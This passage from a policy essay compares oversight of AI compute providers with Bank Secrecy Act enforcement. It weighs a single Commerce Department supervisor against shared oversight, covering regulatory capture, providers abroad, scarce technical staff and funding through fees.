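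FinCEN needed other agencies because it could never have hired enough people to visit every bank and check casher in the country. A Commerce office could visit every large computing provider itself, which weakens one of the best arguments for dividing the work among agencies.

In practice, there would probably be more than five firms. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda also rent out AI chips, and a customer who wanted to split a training run would look for as many sellers as possible. Some of the largest users, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centers instead of renting, so a rule about customers would miss them unless it also covered internal use, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

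Close partnerships between computing providers and AI developers raise a similar problem, because a provider that profits when its customer's model succeeds has a reason to overlook a missing report. In 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power, and Anthropic had close financial ties to Amazon. Heim and colleagues suggested extra outside scrutiny for such pairs, a whistleblower scheme and, if necessary, limits on the partnerships. The BSA offers little guidance on this problem because a bank has less at stake in any single depositor.

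Providers abroad would be harder to reach, as Binance was. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time. American companies owned most of them, but strict American rules could push customers toward the rest. This resembles a bank switching to a more lenient supervisor, but the new supervisor would be in another country, so merging American agencies would not prevent it.

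The shortage of people with the right skills is harder to fix. A bank examiner can learn to read a compliance policy in a training course, but judging whether network traffic comes from training a model takes someone AI companies would also like to hire. The US Tech Force, a federal program to recruit technical staff, began in December 2025 and had brought in only ten people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If Commerce, the NSA, Homeland Security and several states each try to build a team, some may end up with only one or two specialists, too few to check each other's work.

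This seems a stronger reason for a lead agency than anything in the financial record. Banking agencies could divide their work because each had thousands of examiners. One objection is that some of the expertise cannot be moved to Commerce. The NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks depends on classified work, and the Energy Department's laboratories have knowledge of nuclear weapons that Commerce should not try to build from scratch. But these agencies could lend people to a Commerce team or test a model at Commerce's request without supervising the providers.

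### The risks of depending on one agency

A lead agency would deal with the same few companies every week, and those companies would know far more about their own systems than the agency would. Egan and Heim warned that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. They suggested bringing in outside researchers and learning from jurisdictions with more experience of AI regulation, such as the European Union.

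Placing the agency in Commerce may add to the risk, because a department that promotes American cloud companies abroad may be slow to punish them. FinCEN similarly worried that bank regulators might be reluctant to impose BSA penalties. Heim and colleagues, however, saw an advantage in making one department responsible for both the industry's opportunities and its dangers, because it could weigh them together.

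Dividing the work among federal agencies would not necessarily help. An earlier draft of the June 2026 order required a 90-day review of models and gave the government formal authority to evaluate them. The signed version had a voluntary 30-day window and a collaborative framework. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* attributed the change to a pro-industry faction in the White House. That one decision weakened the roles of the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security together, because all three answer to the same president.

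The banking cases suggest that a second supervisor is most useful when it can reach its own view of the facts and act without the first one's permission, as New York did with Standard Chartered. Similarly, California can enforce its own law against a developer even if Commerce decides to wait. But state AI laws apply to developers, so a state that suspected a split training run might have no right to see the computing providers' records. It would need its own power over the providers, or access to a federal database.

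A single agency is also vulnerable to budget cuts. FinCEN could stay small partly because bank regulators such as the OCC had their own income from fees. If Congress cut the budget of the only compute supervisor, no other agency would have examiners to fill in.

Commerce could charge compute providers fees in the same way. Fees would protect the agency from a hostile Congress but make it more dependent on the companies it examines, especially if five of them paid most of the fees. In one respect this danger is smaller than in banking, where a bank can take its fees to another regulator by changing its charter. An American compute provider with a single federal supervisor would have to move its business abroad to leave that supervisor.
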